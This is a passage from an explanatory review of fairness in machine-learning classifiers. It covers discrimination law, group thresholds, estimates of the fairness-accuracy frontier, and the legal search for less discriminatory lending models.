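US law is less clear about using group labels only in training. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that a city could not discard the results of a promotion exam because of the race of those who passed, unless it had strong evidence that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact. But the ruling allows employers to consider how to design a test fairly for all races before they give it. Lipton and colleagues think the ruling fits well with using group labels to train a rule that does not itself use them. They add that intentional discrimination through a proxy,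 such as a literacy test for voters, is still disparate treatment. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended race-conscious admissions at two universities, the Court warned against recreating the same system through essays or other means.

In criminal justice, by contrast, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a due-process challenge to the use of sex in COMPAS scores, because including it made the scores more accurate (*State v. Loomis*, 2016).

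EU law starts from a similar prohibition. Directives 2000/43/EC on race and 2006/54/EC on sex in employment define direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation on grounds of race or sex, respectively. A higher cut-off for one group fits that definition, and better prediction does not generally justify it. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers set premiums by sex.

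The directives permit positive action to compensate for disadvantage, within limits the court has set. In *Marschall* (1997), the court accepted a rule that preferred women over equally qualified men but allowed for individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred a less qualified candidate of the under-represented sex. Group thresholds for parity resemble the Swedish rule more than the tie-breaker in *Marschall*, because they accept people from one group who have lower scores than people they reject from the other.

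In the EU, too, a classifier that doesn't take the group as an input may still discriminate directly. In *CHEZ* (2015), the court held that a measure applied to a whole district could be direct discrimination against its mostly Roma residents if their ethnic origin was the reason for it. Wilms and Heitz ask whether a blind model that ends up with group thresholds discriminates directly or indirectly, but leave the question to further research. A designer who trains a model to equalise two groups' rates has at least made the groups a reason for the model's decisions.

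### For and against blindness

Lipton and colleagues argue for openly using a separate threshold for each group where the law permits it. Group thresholds keep the ranking within each group. A designer can also set them so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place. In the example, this means lowering B's threshold, which accepts more members of B and still accepts everyone in B who was accepted before. Policymakers can discuss two cut-offs more easily than the tuning parameters of a training method. The scores also estimate the outcome as accurately as before, because the designer adjusts only the decisions. Lipton and colleagues concede that in some settings people may see group thresholds as a form of discrimination.

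The four-cell example supports that objection. The group-aware rule for parity rejects some of A's applicants with a score of 0.6 and accepts some of B's with a score of 0.4. Every blind rule gives applicants with the same features the same chance of acceptance, which many people consider a basic requirement of fairness.

Blindness also limits what a hostile or careless decision maker can do. A group-aware bank could accept all of A and none of B, but a blind rule that uses only the four cells can create a gap in acceptance rates of at most 0.40. This protection weakens as the bank collects more data about applicants. Knowing the supermarket raises the largest possible gap to 0.60. Features that let a blind bank reach parity with little loss also make it easier for a blind bank to discriminate.

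## How close do trained classifiers come to the frontier?

In the four-cell example, we can calculate the frontier exactly because the table lists how many people in each cell would repay. A real bank has many features and only a sample of past borrowers, so it has to estimate the scores and then use them to estimate the frontier. Without that estimate, it can't tell whether a classifier performs poorly because of the training method or because no classifier could do better with these features.

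### Bounds from below and above

Every trained classifier proves that one point is achievable. If a bank's model has an accuracy of 0.65 and a gap of 0.05 between the groups, the best possible accuracy at that gap is at least 0.65. Training more models can raise this lower bound, but cannot show that an accuracy of 0.70 is impossible at that gap.

A relaxation gives an upper bound on accuracy by dropping some of the conditions that real classifiers must satisfy and finding the best rates that meet the rest. Every real classifier also meets the remaining conditions, so none can be more accurate than the bound. If a trained model comes close to the bound, it has little room for improvement.

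A very loose relaxation ignores the features altogether. *FACT* (Kim, Chen and Talwalkar, 2020) searches over the eight numbers in the two groups' confusion matrices. These must match each group's actual numbers of positives and negatives, but they are not otherwise limited by what a classifier could achieve with the available data. The method minimises the squared error rate plus a penalty for violating the fairness constraints. In the example, this relaxation allows an accuracy of 1 under equalized odds, which a perfect predictor satisfies, and 0.90 under demographic parity. Group-aware rules can actually reach at most 0.667 and 0.66, respectively. The relaxation is more useful for checking whether the base rates alone rule out a combination of standards, which a lender can do before training anything.

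Wang and colleagues get a tighter bound by taking the features into account again. Their algorithm, described earlier, adds constraints from Blackwell's theorem one at a time, each derived from one way of rewarding decisions.

For equalized odds in the example, with constraints picked by hand, three steps are enough:

1. With no constraints from the features, the best accuracy is 1.
2. If every correct decision earns the same reward, no rule can average more than 0.70. Adding this constraint lowers the bound to 0.70. One solution that still meets it gives both groups an FPR of 0.3 and a TPR of 0.7.
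3. Now reward only correct decisions about group A, and give its positives as a whole the same weight as its negatives as a whole. No rule can raise A's TPR more than 1/3 above its FPR, but in the previous solution the difference is 0.4. Adding this constraint lowers the bound to 0.667, which is the true value.

On real data, the algorithm needs an estimate of how likely each combination of label and group is, given a person's features. Wang and colleagues get this estimate from a trained classifier. If it is poor, the computed upper bound may lie below the true frontier. When the features take only a few values, a linear program can replace the algorithm and find the best acceptance probability for each combination of feature values, as in the example. But twenty yes-or-no features already give more than a million combinations.

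### Close to the bound on Adult and COMPAS

By 2022, researchers had proposed nearly 400 methods for making classifiers fairer, according to a survey that Wang and colleagues cite. Wang's team compared five of these methods with its upper bound, using equalized odds as the fairness constraint. Reduction builds the constraint into training. The other four, including FairProjection, adjust the output of a trained model.

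On Adult and COMPAS, the curves of accuracy against disparity for Reduction and FairProjection came close to the upper bound when the methods started from a nearly optimal classifier. The leading methods also did well from an ordinary one. Results were similar on two further datasets, on credit and on high-school mathematics. Wang and colleagues conclude that inventing more such methods for these standard datasets brings diminishing returns. The features then limit accuracy much more than the training method does, as their experiment with missing data showed.

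The experiment was semi-synthetic. As in their missing-data experiment, Wang and colleagues trained and tested on the same full dataset to remove sampling error. That helps when checking whether a bound is tight, but it means everyone in the test data was also in the training data. A bank uses its classifier on new applicants, where it could fall further short of the frontier.

The features were also few and coarse. For Adult, Wang and colleagues used six, with age grouped into 12 bands and weekly working hours into 14. Their bound applies to classifiers that use these features, and a classifier that also used the rest of the census record might exceed it.

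A designer with good scores can also estimate the frontier without training any fair model. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor, 2024) does this by training a calibrated score for each group, sorting the scores into bins and computing the best performance for each permitted gap in selection rates. If performance means accuracy, setting a separate threshold for each group gives the same curve, but this method also works for other measures, such as the quality of the predicted probabilities.

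They compared their curve with five methods that alter the data so that any classifier trained on it has a limited gap. On a health dataset and two versions of ACSIncome, the curve matched or beat these methods at almost every point. The curve depends on estimated scores, so it isn't a strict upper bound, and a method can occasionally land above it.

### The frontier of a single network

A small neural network may be unable to represent the best rule for a population. Chai and colleagues therefore ask how accurate a network with a given architecture can be at each level of disparity, whatever fairness method one applies.

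Kim and colleagues had estimated such model-specific frontiers by randomly overturning some of a trained classifier's yes-or-no decisions. This confines each group to a quadrilateral inside its ROC region, as shown in the section on true and false positive rates. Chai and colleagues prove that other methods can beat the resulting frontier if the ROC curves are concave. From any point that random overturning can reach, one can lower both groups' FPRs by the same amount until one group reaches its ROC curve. This leaves the TPRs and the gaps unchanged, and it raises accuracy unless a group was already on its curve.

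In the example, the best equalized-odds point from random overturning had an FPR of 0.375, a TPR of 0.625 and an accuracy of 0.625. Both ROC curves reach the same TPR at an FPR of only 0.292. Moving both groups to that point raises accuracy to 0.667, the best possible under equalized odds.

Chai and colleagues propose a different frontier based on limits to accuracy. They train the network without a fairness constraint and assume that no fair version of it can be more accurate, either overall or within a group. The limit for each group is the higher of the accuracies reached on it by training on that group alone and by training on everyone. They then search the rates that satisfy these limits and the fairness constraint for those with the highest accuracy.

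The resulting frontier for equalized odds is almost flat on Adult, COMPAS and CelebA (202,599 photographs of faces). Chai and colleagues take this as evidence that equalized odds doesn't inherently reduce accuracy.

But these limits don't require the rates to lie inside the groups' ROC regions. In the example, the unconstrained rule has an accuracy of 0.70 in each group, so the limits allow an FPR of 0.3 and a TPR of 0.7 in both. This point satisfies equalized odds with no loss of accuracy, but no classifier can achieve it in either group, because both ROC curves have a TPR of only 0.633 at an FPR of 0.3. The same point is one of the solutions to the second step of the hand-picked calculation above, before the constraint that lowered the bound to its true value was added.

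If a rule correctly classifies 70 percent of positives and 70 percent of negatives in every group, its accuracy is 0.70 in each group, whatever the base rate. So whenever the unconstrained network is about equally accurate for both groups, the limits allow equalized odds with almost no loss of accuracy, even if the features don't. A flat curve like this is at best an upper bound, and can't show that the trade-off is avoidable.

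It may not even be an upper bound if the unconstrained network was poorly trained. Cruz and Hardt found that some fairness methods produced models with higher test accuracy than unconstrained models of the same type, possibly because the fairness methods used much more computing time.

### Retraining the last layer

Chai and colleagues also propose a training method, which gives points that a real network reaches. They keep most of a trained network fixed, reduce its output to two numbers per person and retrain only the final linear layer. This layer adds a separate constant for each group, and the training maximises accuracy minus a penalty for disparity. With the layer's other weights fixed, changing the constants is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each group. Retraining those weights too lets the network change how it ranks people.

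The table compares this with two simpler methods. Each entry gives accuracy followed by the gap, both in percent. For the first three datasets, the gap is the difference in TPRs plus the difference in FPRs. The fourth dataset records drug use by 1,885 people and has three possible labels, so its gap is the largest difference for any label.

| Dataset | No constraint | Random overturning | Group thresholds | Retrained last layer |
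|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.6, 38.9 | 62.3, 9.9 | 63.6, 2.2 | 63.9, 1.0 |
| Adult | 85.2, 20.7 | 82.1, 10.8 | 82.1, 3.0 | 83.5, 3.1 |
| CelebA | 82.7, 26.4 | 79.6, 11.8 | 80.8, 5.5 | 81.5, 3.0 |
| Drug use | 70.6, 22.6 | not tested | not tested | 68.8, 5.0 |

Retraining removes most of the gap but lowers accuracy by one to two percentage points. It clearly beats random overturning, as the theory predicts. Its advantage over group thresholds is less certain, because the difference in accuracy is 0.3 to 1.3 points, about as much as the results varied over three runs.

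Retraining for demographic parity also lowered accuracy by one to two points on the first three datasets, and reduced the gaps from 18–23 percent to 1–3 percent. On the drug data, accuracy fell by four points and a gap of 6 percent remained.

Chai and colleagues also estimated how much their method would lose if the error rates had to be exactly equal. They assumed that the network's raw scores follow bell curves with the same spread in every combination of group and label, and got losses of 1.3 points on COMPAS, 2.9 on CelebA and 4.4 on Adult. Nobody knows how much of this loss another method could avoid with the same network, because the flat frontier may lie far above anything the network can achieve.

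### Thresholds on the most accurate model

A much larger study supports the use of simple thresholds. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records each. For each of 11 tests, they took four standard types of model, alone or combined with one of five fairness methods, and trained each of the 20 resulting combinations 50 times with different settings.

They wanted to avoid two mistakes that had made thresholds look worse in earlier comparisons. Researchers had usually required thresholds to equalise error rates exactly but allowed other methods some leeway, and they had often applied thresholds to a weaker model than the one their new method produced.

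Cruz and Hardt solved the first problem with the tolerance described earlier, which lets error rates differ by up to a set amount. For the second, they introduced "unprocessing", which takes the scores from a model trained under a fairness constraint and chooses a new threshold for each group to maximize accuracy alone. This shows how good the underlying scores are, so researchers can compare models that have different levels of disparity.

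In each test, they used one part of the data to choose the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, without considering fairness. They then set group thresholds on that model for every tolerance and measured the results on held-out data. At every level of disparity, this model matched or beat all 1,000 others, within 95 percent confidence intervals.

In three of the five main census tasks, the best scores came from a model that used one of the other fairness methods. The method helped by making the scores more accurate, and thresholds could then control the disparity. But one of these methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

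Cruz and Hardt's study has a different weakness from Wang and colleagues' study. It tests models on new people but compares them only with each other, so if all 1,000 models missed the same pattern in the data, the true frontier could be higher than any of them. Together, the two studies make a stronger case than either alone that, on tables of personal data, good scores with group thresholds come close to the frontier for equalized odds. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. Their thresholds also require knowing each person's group, so the finding offers little help to a lender that must use a group-blind rule.

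### Several standards at once

Setting a separate threshold for each group is often not enough to meet several fairness standards at once. Jiang and Dobriban's method chooses a point in each group's ROC region and reaches it by mixing threshold rules with random decisions. With four gaps between the groups limited to 0.05, its accuracy came within about one percentage point of a benchmark that used the test labels.

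Randomisation changed only about 6 percent of the decisions made by the method's initial threshold rules on COMPAS, and about 3 percent on ACSIncome. An older method that searches over classifiers instead of ROC points also kept the four gaps small on COMPAS, but its accuracy was 0.50, compared with 0.61 for the newer method.

A harder test shows how much the choice of standards matters. Jiang and Dobriban required the five groups in ACSIncome to have similar TPRs, similar shares of positives among the accepted and similar shares of positives among the rejected, with a tolerance of 0.10 for each. Accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.57, but the benchmark was no more accurate, so the rule was close to the frontier for these standards. Few people would call the rule fair, though, because it had a gap of 0.57 in false positive rates and 0.48 in selection rates.

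### Small samples

All these comparisons depend on rates measured in samples, and some of the samples are small. Suppose a bank tests the example's equalized-odds rule, with a TPR of 0.533 in both groups, on 200 new people. If 60 of A's members and 40 of B's would repay, the measured difference between the TPRs has a standard deviation of about 0.10. The bank would need about a hundred times as many people to reduce the standard deviation to 0.01.

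Noise also makes rules look more unfair than they are. Researchers usually report the size of a gap regardless of its direction, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. In this test the average measured gap would be about 0.08, even though the true gap is zero. The problem gets worse with more groups if researchers report the largest gap between any two.

Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, measured the same trained model on two COMPAS test samples and got two different curves of disparity against accuracy. For accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66, disparity is clearly higher on one curve than on the other. Someone who thought the curves came from two methods would wrongly conclude that one method was better.

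Their solution is to put a confidence interval around the whole frontier. They first train one network that takes the penalty on disparity as an extra input, so that changing this input traces the entire curve without training hundreds of separate models. They then measure the network's accuracy and disparity on data held back from training. For accuracy they can use Hoeffding's inequality, which guarantees that with 95 percent confidence the true value is within

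√(ln 40 / (2n))

of the measured one, where n is the number of people. With 2,000 people the margin is 0.03. Applied to the TPR of a group with only 100 positives in the sample, the same formula gives a margin of 0.14.

If a model's disparity is above the interval for its accuracy, a better model probably exists. Sampling error could explain any apparent shortfall when the disparity is within the interval. The lower end of the interval is harder to establish because it depends on how far the trained network is from the best possible one, which can't be determined from any amount of test data.

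Liu and Molinari's more theoretical method estimates how far a given algorithm is from the fairest point on the frontier between two groups' errors. The estimate converges to the true distance as the sample grows.

### From validation data to new people

A designer who picks the best of many models, or fine-tunes thresholds, partly fits the noise in the data used for the choice. The frontier drawn on those data then looks better than it will be for new applicants. Cruz and Hardt avoid this by choosing thresholds on one part of the data and reporting results on another.

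Random overturning was designed to equalise error rates exactly, but in experiments by Chai and colleagues it left gaps of about 10 to 12 percent on the test data. The quadrilaterals calculated from training data differ slightly from those for the test data, so a point that satisfies equalized odds in one sample generally doesn't satisfy it in the other.

Jiang and Dobriban had a milder version of this problem. They tried to limit the gap between groups in the share of positives among the accepted to 0.05, but on new data it averaged 0.07 on both datasets. Their benchmark was fitted to the test labels, so it looks slightly better than any rule could do on new people. Small samples can also make achievable standards look impossible, because the estimated ROC regions may contain no solution when the true ones do.

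More data doesn't help if some outcomes are never recorded. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. In the example, the original rule accepts 100 people, and 70 of them repay. The bank doesn't know how many of the 100 people it rejected would have repaid, so its records are consistent with any accuracy from 0.35 to 0.85.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* works out what we can still learn from such records about the frontier between groups' errors. For certain ways of measuring loss, the records are sometimes enough to prove that the current yes-or-no rule can't be on the frontier, whatever the missing outcomes are. In that case, one can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair under every possible set of missing outcomes. To locate the frontier exactly, a bank needs stronger assumptions.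 The recorded features must account for everything that affected both who got a loan and who would repay, and people with any given set of features must have had some chance of being accepted. A bank that has always rejected everyone below a fixed cut-off doesn't meet the second condition, and would have to lend to some of them to learn how often they repay.

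## Can disparity be cut without losing performance?

A designer can narrow a gap without losing performance only if the current classifier lies inside the frontier, because on the frontier a smaller gap always means lower performance.

Suppose a bank in the running example accepts only the applicants in the 0.8 cell. Its accuracy is 0.65 and its gap in selection rates is 0.30. The bank knows which of the two supermarkets each applicant uses. If it also accepts those in the 0.6 cell who use the second supermarket, it accepts 6 more members of A and 16 more of B. Accuracy rises to 0.67 and the gap falls to 0.20. A bank that accepts everyone in the 0.8 and 0.6 cells has an accuracy of 0.70 and a gap of 0.40. No other rule is as accurate, so this bank can narrow its gap only by making more mistakes.

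In the US, this difference can decide a discrimination case, because a firm may be liable if a less discriminatory alternative would have met its needs.

### The legal test

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employment practice can be illegal because of its effects, even if it applies the same rule to everyone. This doctrine, called disparate impact, now also covers housing and, according to lower courts, credit. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, describe its three steps:

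1. The plaintiff shows that a practice disadvantages a protected group.
2. The firm shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the same need with less disparate impact.

Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. The Supreme Court described the third step, in which the plaintiff must show an alternative, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), and Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. Black and colleagues want firms that use algorithms to have a duty to search for alternatives before they deploy a model. Firms have the data and already compare many models for accuracy, whereas a rejected applicant usually has neither the data nor the expertise.

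The law is also vague about how much an alternative may cost. In 2020 the Department of Housing and Urban Development said that firms need not bear "materially greater costs". In 2023 it said that an alternative does not fail merely because it costs somewhat more. A firm whose classifier is on the frontier has a good defence if the alternative must perform equally well, but a weaker one if a small loss of performance is acceptable.

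Some lenders accept slightly lower performance to reduce disparity. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) reports that a few lenders build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1 to 2 percent of the best. Others search much less. Upturn, a research group that co-wrote the study, says practices varied widely across its 35 interviews.

### Small losses in four public programmes

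In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) found that disparity could be cut with almost no loss of accuracy in four settings where a programme can help only a limited number of cases. Many researchers regard the trade-off as inherent because, as earlier sections explained, a constraint can't improve a rule that is already optimal, and with different base rates even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity.

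| Setting | Aim of the model | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | Choose 500 people at risk of jail for mental-health outreach | Race and ethnicity |
| San Jose, California | Choose apartment buildings likely to have serious safety violations | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| San Salvador, El Salvador | Choose 10,000 students at risk of dropping out | Students of normal age for their grade and older ones |
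| DonorsChoose, a school-funding website | Choose 1,000 funding requests at risk of failing | Schools with more and less poverty |

The first three were projects with government agencies, and the fourth used public data. In each setting, the researchers trained many models and set a separate threshold for each group to equalize TPRs without changing the total number selected. They chose the thresholds on data from one period and tested them on data from a later one.

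Without the adjustment, the TPR was 50 percent higher for white people than for others in the jail data, and the disparity among students reached 250 percent. The adjustment greatly reduced these disparities. The share of actual positives among those selected changed by at most one percentage point in any setting, and no change was statistically significant.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the short lists explain this. When a programme selects few people, those just above and just below the cut-off are all likely to be positives, so exchanging some of them reduces performance only slightly. The loss can be larger when scores are coarse, as in the running example. A bank with money for 50 loans would give them all to applicants in the 0.8 cell, with TPRs of 0.53 in A and 0.20 in B. To equalise the TPRs, it must move about 12 loans from A's 0.8 cell to B's 0.6 cell. Each move reduces expected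 repayments by 0.2, so the share of borrowers who repay falls from 0.80 to 0.75. If B's next applicants had scores of 0.78 instead, the share would fall by about half a percentage point.

The result is compatible with an inherent trade-off, because a frontier can be nearly flat over the range that matters. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses when a programme selects more people, or when the features predict much worse for one group. Their method uses group membership to set thresholds, which a US lender usually can't do. It also equalises TPRs, whereas disparate-impact cases usually concern selection rates.

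### What the base rates allow

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, ask when a firm could eliminate its gap in selection rates without any loss. They define utility as

utility = TPR − w × FPR

where both rates cover the whole population and w is the weight on false positives. Let group 1 be the one with the higher base rate, n₁ and n₂ the sizes of the groups, and n₊ and n₋ the total numbers of positives and negatives. Their theorem is that an alternative with no gap and at least the same utility exists if and only if the firm's current utility is no higher than

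1 − (difference in base rates) × (the smaller of n₁ / n₊ and w × n₂ / n₋)

The proof starts from a perfect classifier, whose utility is 1 and whose gap equals the difference in base rates. Two kinds of mistake narrow this gap. Rejecting a positive from group 1 lowers utility by 1/n₊ and narrows the gap by 1/n₁. Accepting a negative from group 2 lowers utility by w/n₋ and narrows the gap by 1/n₂. The formula uses whichever mistake lowers utility less per unit of gap closed.

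In the running example with w = 1, both kinds of mistake count equally and the bound is 0.8. A perfect classifier could reach parity by rejecting 20 of A's 60 positives, which gives a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0. At any utility above 0.8, some gap must remain. At 0.9, the smallest possible gap is 0.10.

Few real classifiers have a utility near 0.8, so Laufer and colleagues conclude that firms can rarely defend a disparity by saying a trade-off is inevitable. But the theorem allows a rule to pick people by their true labels. A bank could reject exactly 20 of A's positives, along with everyone who would default, only if it already knew who would repay.

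With the example's four cells, the highest possible utility is 0.40. If selection rates must be equal, the best group-aware rule reaches 0.32 and the best group-blind rule reaches 0. A bank with a utility of 0.40 is far below the bound of 0.8, but it can't eliminate its gap in selection rates without losing utility. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable model may not be able to reach every point their theorem allows. The theorem refutes the argument that different base rates alone make a disparity unavoidable, but a firm could still argue that its features do.

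### Many models with the same accuracy

Training the same kind of model twice, with a different random seed or sample, often gives two models that are equally accurate but classify many individuals differently. This is called model multiplicity. Black and colleagues infer from it that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists. They cite the online lender Upstart, whose independent monitor found models with less disparate impact and comparable performance despite searching only part of the modelling process.

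However, equally accurate rules can also have the same disparity. In the running example, a bank that accepts only the 0.8 cell and a bank that accepts the top three cells both have an accuracy of 0.65. They make different decisions for half the population, but both have a gap of 0.30. The formula in the section on group-blind rules shows that any two blind rules that use only the four cells and have the same accuracy also have the same gap. But if a court compared selection rates by their ratio, as the four-fifths rule does, the bank that accepts three cells would look much less discriminatory (0.67 against 0.25).

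Laufer and colleagues tested how much a firm can gain just by retraining. On the Adult census data, with women and men as the groups, they trained 10,000 models for each method. They drew up to 100 of these at random, chose the one with the smallest gap on an evaluation set, and measured it on separate test data. They repeated this 2,000 times. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the models drawn. Changes are in percentage points, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

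| Model | What varied | Change in gap | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5* | −1.1 |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7* | −1.9* |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0* | +1.2* |
| Random forest | Random seed | −0.6* | +1.3* |

The random forest gained utility and reduced the gap, so the average forest was inside the frontier. But the gap shrank by one percentage point at most, and the forest had the widest gap of the three kinds of model. Logistic regression lost utility. No change was significant on German Credit, which has only 1,000 people and had a small initial gap.

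Choosing the fairest of many models also helps less when all of them have similar disparities. In the jail data, Rodolfa and colleagues found significant disparities in every model before they adjusted the thresholds.

### When can a search stop?

A firm can always train another model, and critics of a duty to search for less discriminatory ones object that nobody has said when the firm may stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) offers a stopping rule. The firm decides how much a reduction in disparity is worth relative to the cost of training a model, and stops when the expected gain from one more model no longer justifies that cost.

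The expected gain is the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The firm knows neither number, so the rule uses upper limits. After t models, with t at least 2, the chance is at most

1 − ((t − 1) / δ + 1)^(−1 / (t − 1))

This limit holds for every t at once with probability 1 − δ, so a firm can check it after each model without weakening the guarantee. With δ = 0.05, the limit is about 11 percent after 60 models and 1 percent after 1,000. An improvement can't be larger than the remaining gap, so if the best of 1,000 models has a gap of 0.10, the expected gain from training another is at most 1 percent of 0.10, or 0.001. Because firms measure gaps on limited data, the full guarantee also needs an assumption about how far the best model's measured gap could fall below its true gap by chance.

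Hays and colleagues tested the rule on three public datasets about income, employment and mortgages, using three standard model types. The gap in selection rates between white and non-white people often varied by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five points. After about 60 models, the true expected gain from training another model was hundredths of a percentage point. In several cases, the gains became extremely small after fewer than ten models.

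The rule usually stopped tens of models later than it would have with perfect information. The extra models cost little here, at about 0.004 cents each to train, but large commercial models cost more.

A large lender would probably find a narrower spread in disparity than these experiments did. Each experiment started from a sample of 3,000 people, and models vary more when trained on less data. Lenders may have records of millions of people, and Hays and colleagues expect retraining to help them less. The certificate also covers only the training procedure that the firm repeats, so a plaintiff could still argue that different features would have narrowed the gap, as splitting B's third cell did in the running example.

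### Searching for the best alternative

A firm could try to find the least discriminatory model directly instead of retraining at random. Laufer and colleagues prove that this is hard in general, even if the firm knows each cell's score and how many members of each group the cell contains. With n cells, there are 2ⁿ deterministic group-blind rules. Deciding whether any of them has a smaller gap with no loss of utility is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

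The proof takes a known hard problem, deciding whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to zero, and turns it into a search for an alternative. Each positive number becomes a cell containing only members of group 1, and each negative number becomes a cell containing only members of group 2, with larger numbers giving proportionally larger cells. Accepting a set of these cells gives equal selection rates exactly when their numbers add up to zero. The firm's current rule has a gap so small that only exactly equal rates would improve on it.

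This difficulty matters little if the law ignores tiny improvements. Laufer and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a gap within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest possible, in time at most proportional to n³/ε. Randomisation would also make the problem easy, because the firm could then find the best acceptance probabilities with a linear program. But both methods need the true scores, which a firm can only estimate.

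In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) reject randomisation for lenders because a rejected applicant could apply again. They instead search all linear classifiers, using software that finds an exact solution if it has enough time. The software minimises the gap in false negative rates between groups while keeping the overall false negative and false positive rates no higher than those of the lender's model. It also gives a lower limit on the gap, which a lender can use to show that no linear model would do better on the same data.

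The 18 audits covered three datasets, two kinds of baseline model and three scenarios for how lending conditions might change. For random forests, which aren't linear, the audits allowed error rates to rise by up to half a percentage point. Every audit found an alternative, and in 14 the software proved that the alternative was the best linear one. In one audit of home-equity applications, the gap between people with short and long credit files fell from 13.9 to 3.3 percent.

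### Alternatives that fail on new applicants

These gains were measured on the data the software searched. On separate test data, the gap still shrank in 15 of the 18 audits, which Gillis and colleagues take as evidence that the gains generalise. But the alternatives also had a higher false positive rate than the baseline in 15 audits, so they usually approved more of the people who would default. Only two of the 18 narrowed the gap without raising either error rate.

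In the home-equity audit, the gap on test data fell from 10.2 to 2.3 percent, while both error rates rose by about one percentage point, a trade-off a lender might accept. The German Credit results were much worse. One alternative rejected no creditworthy applicants in the audit data but 21 percent in the test data, and its false positive rate rose from 29 to 62 percent. The audit set had only about 200 people and the model had 56 features, so the software could fit patterns specific to those people.

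Laufer and colleagues show that a court would face an extreme form of the same problem. A plaintiff with enough freedom can almost always construct an alternative that looks better than the firm's model on data both sides have already seen. For example, a rule could accept exactly the people who repaid in the firm's old data, and everyone in the data collected since. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but it would be useless for lending.

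Developers normally guard against this by testing on held-out data, but in a court case such data may not exist. Laufer and colleagues therefore propose that an alternative should count only if we can reasonably expect it to be as accurate as the firm's model on future applicants, with a significantly smaller gap. To judge this, a court has to consider more than the measured rates. For example, it should be more sceptical of a complex neural network than of a simple model that resembles the firm's own.

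Judging a firm's choice in hindsight can also be unfair to the firm. Suppose it picks one of two models that look identical during development. If the other turns out to have a smaller gap among later applicants, the plaintiff can present it as an alternative, although the firm had no reason to prefer it. In the retraining experiment, the random forest with the smallest gap on the evaluation data also had the smallest gap on the test data in only 30 to 37 percent of searches. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory. For this reason, Laufer and colleagues think it may be unwise to punish firms for considering and rejecting such a model.

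### Disparate impact at the end of 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the doctrine. An executive order of April 2025 told them to give cases based on it low priority. The Federal Trade Commission ended its enforcement in August 2026, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and other agencies had already done, Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the employment guidelines, described earlier, was part of this retreat. A few years before, the CFPB had called on lenders to search for less discriminatory models.

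The doctrine's legal basis differs between fields. In employment, it is part of Title VII, so agencies can't repeal it. In housing, the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims in *Inclusive Communities* (2015). The basis is weakest in credit. Gillis and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows such claims, although lower courts and the CFPB had accepted them.

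In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements that act, and it has since changed the regulation. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over three protections that the change eliminated or narrowed (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This is the second suit against the change, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

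Even before these changes, courts rarely reached the question of alternatives in lending cases, and regulators' cases usually settled first. So there is little case law on how thoroughly a lender must search for alternatives or how much performance it must give up.

States can enforce their own laws whatever the federal agencies do. In 2024, New York's financial regulator told insurers to look for less discriminatory alternatives when they develop algorithms. New Jersey's attorney general told firms to do the same in 2025, in guidance on the state's general law against discrimination.

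## Which point on the frontier should be chosen?

A frontier shows a designer which rules are worth considering, but choosing among them takes a judgement about whose mistakes matter and how much. Suppose a hospital must use a group-blind classifier, groups A and B are equally large, and three rules are available. (This example is separate from the bank's four cells.)

| Rule | A's error | B's error | Average error | Worse group's error | Gap |
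|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-average | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Worst-group | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.205 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Equal-error | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

Liang and colleagues describe a type of designer for each of the last three columns. A utilitarian minimises the error in the whole population and picks the low-average rule. A Rawlsian minimises the higher of the two groups' errors and picks the worst-group rule. An egalitarian minimises the gap and picks the equal-error rule, although it gives both groups more errors than either alternative. The equal-error rule is on the fairness-accuracy frontier only because the features here are skewed towards A.

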